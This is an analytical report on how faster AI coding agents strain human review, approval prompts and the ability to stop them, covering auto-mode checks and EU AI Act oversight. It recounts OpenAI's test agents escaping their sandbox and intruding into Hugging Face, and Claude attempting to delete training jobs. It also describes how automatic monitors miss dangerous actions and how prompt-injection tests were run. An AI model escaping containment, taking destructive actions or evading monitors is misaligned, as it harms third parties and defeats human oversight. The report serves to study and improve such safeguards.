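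Customers can pay more to keep the cache longer. Anthropic charges $8 instead of $5 per million tokens to store a conversation on Opus 5.5 for an hour, which would add 72 cents over the example run. A single review near the end would recover that cost if it lasted between five minutes and an hour. OpenAI sells storage for 30 minutes or, at twice the price, for 12 hours. On GPT-6.1 Sol, the 12-hour option would add 60 cents to the run and save about 58 cents for a late review that lasts more than half an hour. It is therefore worth buying only if the agent is likely to stop for a long review more than once.

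## How much of a fast agent's work a person can read

A speed tier makes an agent faster but doesn't change how fast a person can read its work. Even at standard speed, a model writes about ten times as fast as people read, so nobody can read everything live. The higher speed mainly makes finished work accumulate faster, and it also shortens the waits during which people do something else.

### Reading speed and output speed

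*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute. The normal speed of 300 that textbooks had long given came largely from tests with short, easy passages.

English text has about four tokens for every three words, so a reading speed of 238 words per minute is about 5.3 tokens per second. The table compares that speed with the output speeds estimated earlier. The last column shows how long the model takes to write the roughly 19,000 tokens a person reads in an hour.

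| Service | Tokens per second | Multiple of reading speed | Time to write an hour's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 10× | 6 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast mode maximum | 134 | 25× | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast maximum | 430 | 80× | 44 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast preview maximum | 750 | 140× | 25 seconds |

Practice won't enable people to read as fast as a model generates text. Brysbaert cites a review that concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. That limit is about 22 tokens per second, less than half of standard output speed.

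Code is no easier to follow as a model writes it. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, tracked the eye movements of 53 programmers as they read short Java programs, some of which appeared on the screen gradually. GPT-5 writes about 99 tokens per second, but the researchers slowed the display to three to five tokens per second (one every 200 to 340 milliseconds), which participants in their pilot studies could follow comfortably. These programs took up to 30 seconds to appear, and GPT-5 would have written each one in 1.5 seconds or less.

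Watching code appear is a poor way to read it in any case. Su and colleagues point out that expert programmers jump between the parts that matter instead of reading from top to bottom, and pay more attention to the line that declares a function than to the code inside it. A live display shows code in the order the model writes it, which is rarely the order an expert would read it in.

A whole agent run is far longer than these programs. In the earlier one-hour example, the agent writes 160,000 tokens, which would take a person more than eight hours to read. Fast mode cuts the run to 28 minutes but doesn't change the reading time.

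For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watch an agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running account of its work illegible. One participant without a technical background couldn't judge it at all and said they "basically trust it."

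### Reading the finished change

Reviewers can skip most of this text and read only the result. In software teams, the result is usually a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before adding them to the main version of the program. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the median pull request had 61 lines in April 2026. If a line has about ten tokens, reading it takes two minutes at the speed of ordinary prose.

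Checking a code change takes much longer than reading it. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a reviewer may easily spot an obvious error in the changed lines, but the change can also break code that depends on it and doesn't appear in the pull request. Errors are harder to find in pull requests that mix unrelated tasks.

For a team that reviews finished changes, the number of changes per day matters more than tokens per second. Whether a faster agent produces more than its reviewer can handle depends on how close the reviewer already was to that limit.

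### A queue of finished changes

Suppose that a reviewer needs an average of 40 minutes per change and does nothing else, which allows 12 changes in an eight-hour day. Agents running at standard speed deliver 8 changes a day. If changes arrive at random times and the reviewer takes them in order, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from delivery to the end of the review:

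time in days = 1 ÷ (changes the reviewer can handle per day − changes that arrive per day).

If 8 changes arrive per eight-hour day and 12 can be reviewed, each change takes an average of 1 ÷ (12 − 8), or a quarter of a day, to get through review. On average, it spends 80 minutes waiting and 40 minutes under review.

The team now turns on a faster tier. Fast mode would make the median Codex call in *TraceLab* 1.4 times as fast. If the team's agents speed up by that much, they deliver about 11 changes a day. With the 2.1 times speedup estimated for fast mode from the Cerebras test, they would deliver about 17.

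| Changes delivered per day | Share of the day spent reviewing | Average time until reviewed | Average number on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 2 hours | 2 |
| 11 | 92% | 8 hours | 11 |
| 17 | 100% | Keeps rising | Grows by 5 a day |

Going from 8 changes a day to 11 adds 38% to the work, but each change takes four times as long to get through review. At 11, the reviewer has too little slack to catch up quickly after a few long reviews or a busy morning. At 17, the reviewer falls five changes further behind each day, so about 100 are waiting after 20 working days.

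The formula assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 40 minutes, a change would take just over half a day instead of a full day at 11 arrivals a day. At 17 arrivals a day, the backlog would grow just as fast, because its growth depends only on the averages.

To keep up with 17 changes a day, the reviewer would have to cut the average review from 40 minutes to 28. Restoring the original two-hour turnaround would mean cutting it to 23 minutes. The reviewer could keep the same care and turnaround by reviewing 8 of the 17 changes and letting the other 9 through unread. Adding a second reviewer would also solve the problem, but the price of a speed tier doesn't include that cost.

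The most important assumption is that a team with faster agents produces more changes. That holds only if people have more tasks ready to assign. The long idle periods in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* suggest that many users couldn't keep a faster agent busy. If the team has only eight tasks a day, each change arrives a little sooner, but the reviewer still gets eight.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

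He et al. studied a real increase of about this size. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code with no token limits. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that using AI raised output to about 1.5 times its previous level, though stricter comparisons gave smaller effects. Reviewers received all the extra work, whatever its cause.

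The company also had more active developers than before, so the total number of pull requests grew faster than the number per developer.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1× | 3.1× |
| People who review | 1× | 1.5× |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number approved without a comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received no human review rose from 11% to 32% as the total tripled, so if the figures in the table cover the same months, about nine times as many went without human review as before.

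Careful review also became slower. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of the review. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall delays at the company fell again, but He and colleagues attribute this to the company sending fewer changes through careful review.

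Reviewers gave AI-written changes at least as much scrutiny as other changes. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company labeled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as the rest. They also got about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Changes of both kinds got less review than before because there were so many of them.

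Review was different in public projects, where *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub repositories. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. When people took part, they often gave the agent further instructions rather than judging its work independently.

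The reduced review at the software company did no visible damage. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and developers don't undo a change because of a defect they haven't noticed. The data that He and colleagues used didn't cover outages or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

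### More code, few more releases

A much larger study suggests that in many other places, too, people delay the work after it is written. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' activity changed.

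With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The gain shrinks at each stage, and the later stages include reviewing the code and deciding what to ship.

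Demirer and colleagues measure this effect with an elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At 0, output depends only on the scarcer input, just as a shop with few right shoes can sell few pairs, however many left shoes it has. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it.

An elasticity that low leaves little room for a faster model. Suppose that generated code and human review matter equally at one stage, and that people spend as much time on review as before. The formula behind the elasticity then gives

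output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3),

where both inputs start at 1. If agents produce 2.5 times as much code, output rises by 23%. If they produce 8 times as much, it rises by 26%, and no further amount of code would add more than a fraction of a percentage point. The equal weights are invented, but any weights lead to a ceiling. People could raise it by spending the time they save on writing code on reviewing it.

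Some of the extra releases may not matter much. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. They found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in total use. They can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

Neither study measured the effect of a speed tier, and the software company's records don't show which model a developer used or at what speed. Reviewers probably respond to a doubled load in much the same way whether it comes from better tools or faster ones, so the company's experience is a reasonable guide to what would happen if a speed tier doubled the number of changes. But a team can turn on fast mode in an afternoon, while the company's changes took ten months to double, and it had time to set up automated review.

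### Missed defects and misplaced trust

The harm from less thorough human review depends on how many problems reviewers used to catch. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved. It also cites Microsoft research that found only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. Many faulty changes would therefore have got through even with the earlier level of review.

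Review also teaches reviewers and helps people understand the program as a whole. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from practitioners' writing about code review. In this theory, a large volume of AI-generated code makes reviews shallower. Reviewers then learn less and become less able to review such code later, and fewer people understand the whole program. The theory plausibly explains how these losses might build up without appearing in two years of merge rates, but it rests on opinions rather than measurements.

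AI reviewers can keep pace with AI authors, and the share of changes they review at the software company shows how readily a team will use them. But their verdicts can be wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. Claude Haiku at high effort accepted 28 of these patches, though in 16 cases its review named the defect. It may have treated the behavior in question as outside the task's requirements. A person could have caught those 16 defects by reading the full reviews instead of only checking for approval.

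Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said they were less willing to accept an AI-generated change without further explanation than a human-written one, even when both had passed the automated tests. This held for all eight kinds of change covered. The gap was widest for refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The survey probably exaggerates the difference, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

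These survey answers describe what reviewers would like to do. At the software company, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the increase. A reviewer who reports being suspicious of AI-written code can still approve it on a day when 17 changes are waiting.

Speed may also affect trust. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, and many participants took a delay as a sign that the model was deliberating. People might therefore slightly underrate a fast agent's work.

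Despite the lower ratings, the logs showed no effect of the delay on how people used the assistant. The experiment varied the wait before the first token, which Anthropic's fast mode doesn't change, and kept the output speed at 25 tokens per second. People also don't always take a long delay as a sign of careful thought. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people found virtual characters less competent and less engaging when the characters took longer to reply.

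### Short waits and attention

Speed can make review harder, but it can also help the reviewer concentrate. Someone who waits two minutes for an agent may start on something else and then need time to get back into the original task. Jeffrey Wang, the OpenAI researcher quoted by Er, says that avoiding such switches with Ultrafast makes him "way more productive." OpenAI also says that teams can examine a result and run the next experiment "without breaking their flow."

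Pu and colleagues' study of waiting supports the first part of this argument. They observed 16 people using agents to make short videos or build small web tools. In the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits. They answered messages, shopped, read lunch menus or worked with other agents. Ten of the 16 weren't quite happy with how they had spent the time. One said "your vigilance is everywhere," describing having to keep checking on the agent while doing another task.

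Returning to a task can take longer than the wait did. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites estimates that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. It also cites a study of 17 developers in which self-interruptions could do more harm than external ones. Developers interviewed for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) said they build up concentration gradually, with effort, before distractions fall away.

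A glance at email during a short wait presumably takes less time than these figures suggest, but even small losses add up. Ten waits of 76 seconds come to less than 13 minutes. If a person leaves during 46% of them, as Pu's participants did, and loses three minutes each time, that adds another 14 minutes. The time saved by a faster agent could then be about twice the reduction in waiting time, and the break-even price of an hour saved would fall by half.

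It is less clear how much faster the agent must be. According to long-standing design guidelines reviewed by Tan and colleagues, users' attention drifts after about 10 seconds of waiting, and they become likely to switch to another task at around 15. If writing takes up the same share of a 76-second wait as in the Cerebras test, fast mode, at 2.5 times the output speed, would cut the wait to 36 seconds, and Ultrafast, at 14 times, would cut it to 14 seconds. Wang was describing Ultrafast, and these figures suggest that fast mode wouldn't give users the same experience.

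Even Ultrafast may take at least 10 seconds on short coding requests. The model's part of the median *TraceLab* request took 28.8 seconds. If half of that was the wait for the first token at each step, as the Codex figures suggest, fast mode would reduce the total to 20 seconds, and a 14-fold increase in output speed would reduce it to 15 seconds.

None of these experiments compares waits of a minute with waits of a few seconds. Pu and colleagues didn't vary the length of the wait, and the longest wait Tan tested was 20 seconds, during short tasks that participants had signed up to do. Wang works for the company that sells the service, and the remark appeared in an announcement by the company that supplied the service's chips.

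A faster agent also leaves people less time to review and plan while it runs. Some of Pu's participants used the wait to read the code the agent had just produced or to think about what to ask for next. With an agent that answers in 14 seconds, they would have to set aside time for this afterwards, and the interface wouldn't require them to.

A better interface can keep people on the task without a faster model. Pu and colleagues added a chat panel beside the agent for one of each participant's two tasks. The panel listed decisions the agent had made and suggested ideas to explore. The median wait was 72 seconds, almost the same as with the ordinary interface, but participants left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits. Some also learned from the list of decisions what they had forgotten to specify, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. Participants rated their mental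 effort higher with the panel, at a median of 5 out of 7 compared with 2.5 for the ordinary interface.

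## Approving and stopping a fast agent

A finished change can wait in a queue, but an agent that needs permission to run a command stops until someone answers. A faster model doesn't shorten that wait, so approvals take up a larger share of each task's time. If nobody has to approve its actions, a faster agent completes more of them before a person can notice a mistake and stop it.

### Time spent waiting for approval

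Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes at standard speed, stops ten times for permission and waits two minutes for each answer. The task takes 80 minutes, and 25% of that is waiting. At the 5.6-fold speed-up in the Cerebras test, the agent's own work takes 11 minutes, but the ten waits still take 20 minutes, or 65% of the total.

| Output speed | Agent's working time | Total with ten approvals | Share spent waiting | Speed-up of the whole task |
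|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 minutes | 80 minutes | 25% | 1× |
| 2.5× | 28 minutes | 48 minutes | 42% | 1.7× |
| 8× | 14 minutes | 34 minutes | 60% | 2.4× |
| 14× | 11 minutes | 31 minutes | 65% | 2.6× |

The fastest tier saves the same 49 minutes with or without approvals. On that tier, approval prompts are the largest remaining delay, and turning them off would cut the task from 31 minutes to 11.

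The prompts also come closer together. At standard speed, the agent works for six minutes between prompts, long enough for the user to do something else. At 14 times the output speed, it works for about one minute. A user who stays at the screen could answer each prompt in ten seconds, and the ten waits would then total less than two minutes. But an average reader needs all ten seconds to read about 40 words, which leaves no time to consider whether the command is safe.

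### What people do with approval prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required approval before it ran commands or changed files, and many users turned the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

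Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. A faster model would presumably prevent some of that 17%, so users could interrupt less while supervising just as carefully. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons and, to protect privacy, could not read the conversations to check them. The data cover only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

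By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. To find out whether people notice the unsafe ones, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

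The testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

These testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. They used a practice environment that contained none of their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The 13.6% may therefore understate how often developers protect their own systems.

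The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The practice environment was the same throughout, so it doesn't explain the decline. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, which could explain some of it.

If the number of prompts is what tires people, a speed tier tires them sooner. If an agent prompts the user after every six minutes of work at standard speed, and each answer takes two minutes, the user has answered fifty prompts after 6 hours and 40 minutes. At 14 times the output speed, the user gets there in about two and a half hours.

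Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where a person approved the actions and 2.4% of those where the automatic check made the decisions. A model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences between users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

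On August 14, Anthropic made this automatic check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Most users now see routine approval prompts only if they choose to. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

### Actions before a stop

Without approval prompts, a person has to notice a problem and interrupt the agent. Suppose an agent acts every 20 seconds and spends 88.5% of that time generating text, as in the Cerebras example. At 2.5 times the output speed, generation takes 7.1 seconds instead of 17.7, so the agent acts every 9.4 seconds. At 14 times, it acts every 3.6 seconds.

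| Time until someone stops the agent | Standard | 2.5× | 8× | 14× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 actions | 6 | 13 | 17 |
| 10 minutes | 30 actions | 64 | 133 | 168 |
| 1 hour | 180 actions | 384 | 798 | 1,010 |

To stop the agent within three actions, the user has a minute at standard speed, 28 seconds at 2.5 times that speed and 11 seconds at 14 times. In that time, the user must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and press the stop button.

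Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million tool calls made through its API, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the example agent would take one or two irreversible actions an hour at standard speed and about eight at 14 times the output speed.

For an agent's most harmful actions, a person's reaction time makes no difference. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to run deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and Anthropic says auto mode caught the commands before they ran. If they had run, pressing a stop button a few seconds later would not have prevented the damage, whatever the model's speed.

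### How long it took to notice the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not running in customers' fast-mode sessions, but the incident is unusually well documented, and the dates show that people can take days to notice what agents are doing.

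OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates. The one for Hugging Face's announcement comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI staff to a security test. On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| July 5 | Another alert follows an outage. OpenAI takes the affected service offline and resumes security tests on July 7. |
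| July 8 | Agents in new tests gain access to the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity in its own systems prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests. |
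| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

OpenAI took about a day to act on the alert of July 19, but that alert came 11 days after the agents first reached the internet, when the attack was already over. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents' activity peaked on July 11 and dropped sharply toward the end of July 13. They think it dropped partly because many of the agents' runs had ended.

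The date Hugging Face noticed the intrusion is less clear. On Thursday, July 16, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after a weekend of activity, which suggests July 13 or later. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean detection on about July 11 if the attack ended on July 13.

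Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to skybrian's summary in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That averages fewer than three actions a minute over four and a half days, about the pace of the single standard-speed agent in the example. The pace was higher at the peak, and some actions may have left no record, but the total was large mainly because the activity lasted for days.

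Detecting problems sooner can therefore do more than slowing the model down. Returning from 14 times the standard output speed to standard speed cuts the number of actions before a stop by a factor of 5.6, while noticing the problem in one hour instead of two days cuts it by a factor of 48. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

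A quick alert doesn't stop an agent if the person who receives it decides to let the agent continue, as happened on June 27. That alert concerned an earlier test, and stopping the test might not have prevented the later intrusion. But OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A rule could make stopping the default by suspending a test until someone has explained the alert.

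Faster models can also help the people responding, which is why OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast during system failures. A person would need about 47 hours to read the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's records at ten seconds each. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from those records in hours, and estimates that this would usually take days.

### Arrangements that remain practical

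People can't carefully approve every action of a fast agent or count on stopping it in time. They can still decide what it may do without asking, and closely review a smaller number of decisions. Five arrangements do this in different ways, and each leaves some errors for others to catch.

| Arrangement | What the person still decides | What the person misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible actions | Whether each of these actions goes ahead | Reversible damage that builds up, and actions wrongly classed as reversible |
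| Review of plans and results | The approach, and whether to accept the work | Departures from the plan, and harm done along the way |
| Sampling | Which runs to inspect, and what to change afterwards | Rare errors in runs that nobody inspects |
| Spending and rate limits | How much the agent may do before it stops | Any harmful action that fits within the limit |
| Automatic checks with a person behind them | The rules, and the cases the check passes on | Dangerous actions that the check allows |

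If the agent asks permission only for irreversible actions, most of the waiting disappears. At one action every 20 seconds, the one-hour run contains 180 actions. If 0.8% of them are irreversible, the agent asks once or twice instead of ten times. At 14 times the output speed, the task then takes about 14 minutes on average, and waiting takes up 21% of that time instead of 65%. The user may also read the prompts more carefully when there are so few.

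This saving depends on the kind of work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic assessed, and developers can undo most changes to code. An agent that pays invoices or answers customers would have to ask for approval far more often. Someone also has to classify actions as reversible or irreversible in advance, which isn't always simple, since deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if there is a backup.

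Reviewing a plan lets a person decide before the agent acts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts. That suggests they read plans more closely, although they may reject many because they prefer another approach. If the user in the example spent five minutes on a plan and then let the agent work without interruption, the review would take about a third of the task's time at the highest speed.

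The agent can also stop to ask the user for a decision. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. Reviewing the result is a further safeguard, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

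When an agent gets faster, a reviewer can still find recurring errors by sampling its runs. If an error affects 10% of runs and the reviewer inspects 20 randomly chosen runs a week, the chance of finding at least one example is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, even if the agent completes ten times as many runs. But the chance of finding an error that occurs only once falls from 20% among 100 runs to 2% among 1,000. Sampling therefore suits work in which a single error does little harm and the team can correct the agent's instructions afterwards.

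An automatic spending cap limits the cost of a runaway agent, and a limit on how often it acts can restore some of the time to intervene that people lose with a faster model. The team could let the agent read, write and test at full speed but change live systems only once a minute. A person who takes ten minutes to react would then face at most ten such changes instead of up to 168. Providers' limits on fast mode don't serve this purpose, since Claude Code continues at standard speed when it reaches one, according to Anthropic.

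Of these arrangements, only automatic checks can examine every action before it happens and keep pace with the model. In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, because developers can undo the edits. A separate model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this second model first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reviews the actions it flagged more slowly.

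In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions, the second look reduced the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. At those rates, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would have about four blocked by mistake instead of 85. But the second look also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

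If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user. In an automated session with no user, it shuts down. The user sees a few difficult cases, but at high speed three blocks could come within about ten seconds, and the user may need time to work out what the agent was trying to do.

Requiring a person to approve every command the check allows would add little protection. In the experiment with paid testers, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

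If the check takes one second, it makes each action 5% slower at standard speed and 28% slower at 14 times the standard output speed. A team paying for speed may therefore be tempted to drop the check.

Most of the evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic or from companies it hired. One of those companies, Trajectory Labs, tested whether malicious instructions in material the agent reads could take control of the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the testers had tuned the scenarios against an older Claude model. An attacker who tuned them against the newer models might do better.

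Willison (2026) agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could do harm with. An agent without a password to the live database can't delete its contents, however fast it runs, though it also can't do work that needs the database.

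### Electronic trading as a precedent

Stock trading changed in a similar way decades earlier, when computers began placing orders faster than people could check them. In the best-known failure, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth ran old code that kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight made over four million trades from 212 customer orders.

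Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that placed the orders. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. It took them most of an hour to find the right thing to stop.

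Regulators therefore rely on controls that act before a person does. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. EU rules that have applied since 2018 require trading firms to issue alerts within five seconds of a problem and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. They also require a trading program to shut off after it repeats itself a set number of times and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

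The same design suits agents that buy things, make payments or rent computers, because software can compare an amount with a limit. It works less well for most other actions. The same delete command can clear temporary files in one folder and destroy a company's records in another. Whether the command is safe depends on the situation and on what the user wanted, so Anthropic uses a model to judge it.

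An agent is also harder to stop cleanly than a trading system. A trading firm that cancels its outstanding orders knows which trades remain, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new. Its owner needs a way to return both systems to a working state.

A rejected order fails, but a blocked agent usually looks for another way to finish its task, so a limit on one tool may not hold if the agent can do the same thing with another. Knight bore most of its own loss, but the agents in the July incident harmed a different company, and a limit on their owner's spending would not have detected that harm.

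### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the developer must design the system so that overseers can detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

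These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists no change to Article 14 itself.

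The Commission may limit Article 14 and other requirements for products where existing product law gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2, 2027, to specify these cases. For machinery, it must write comparable requirements into the separate machinery rules.

Article 14 would generally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but it won't cover most of the agents described here, since speed and autonomy alone don't make a coding agent high-risk. If the ranking agent rejects one applicant every 20 seconds, an overseer who needs a minute to spot a fault can stop it after three rejections. At 14 times the output speed, the agent would reject 17 applicants in that minute.

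Article 14 sets no maximum time for a stop, but it requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could therefore argue that a faster agent needs stricter measures. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Switching to a faster tier might not count as such a change because the tier runs the same model, even though the overseer has less time.

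Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not prevent overreliance, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated.

The Act goes further for one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A faster model doesn't weaken this protection, because any action still has to wait for their confirmation.
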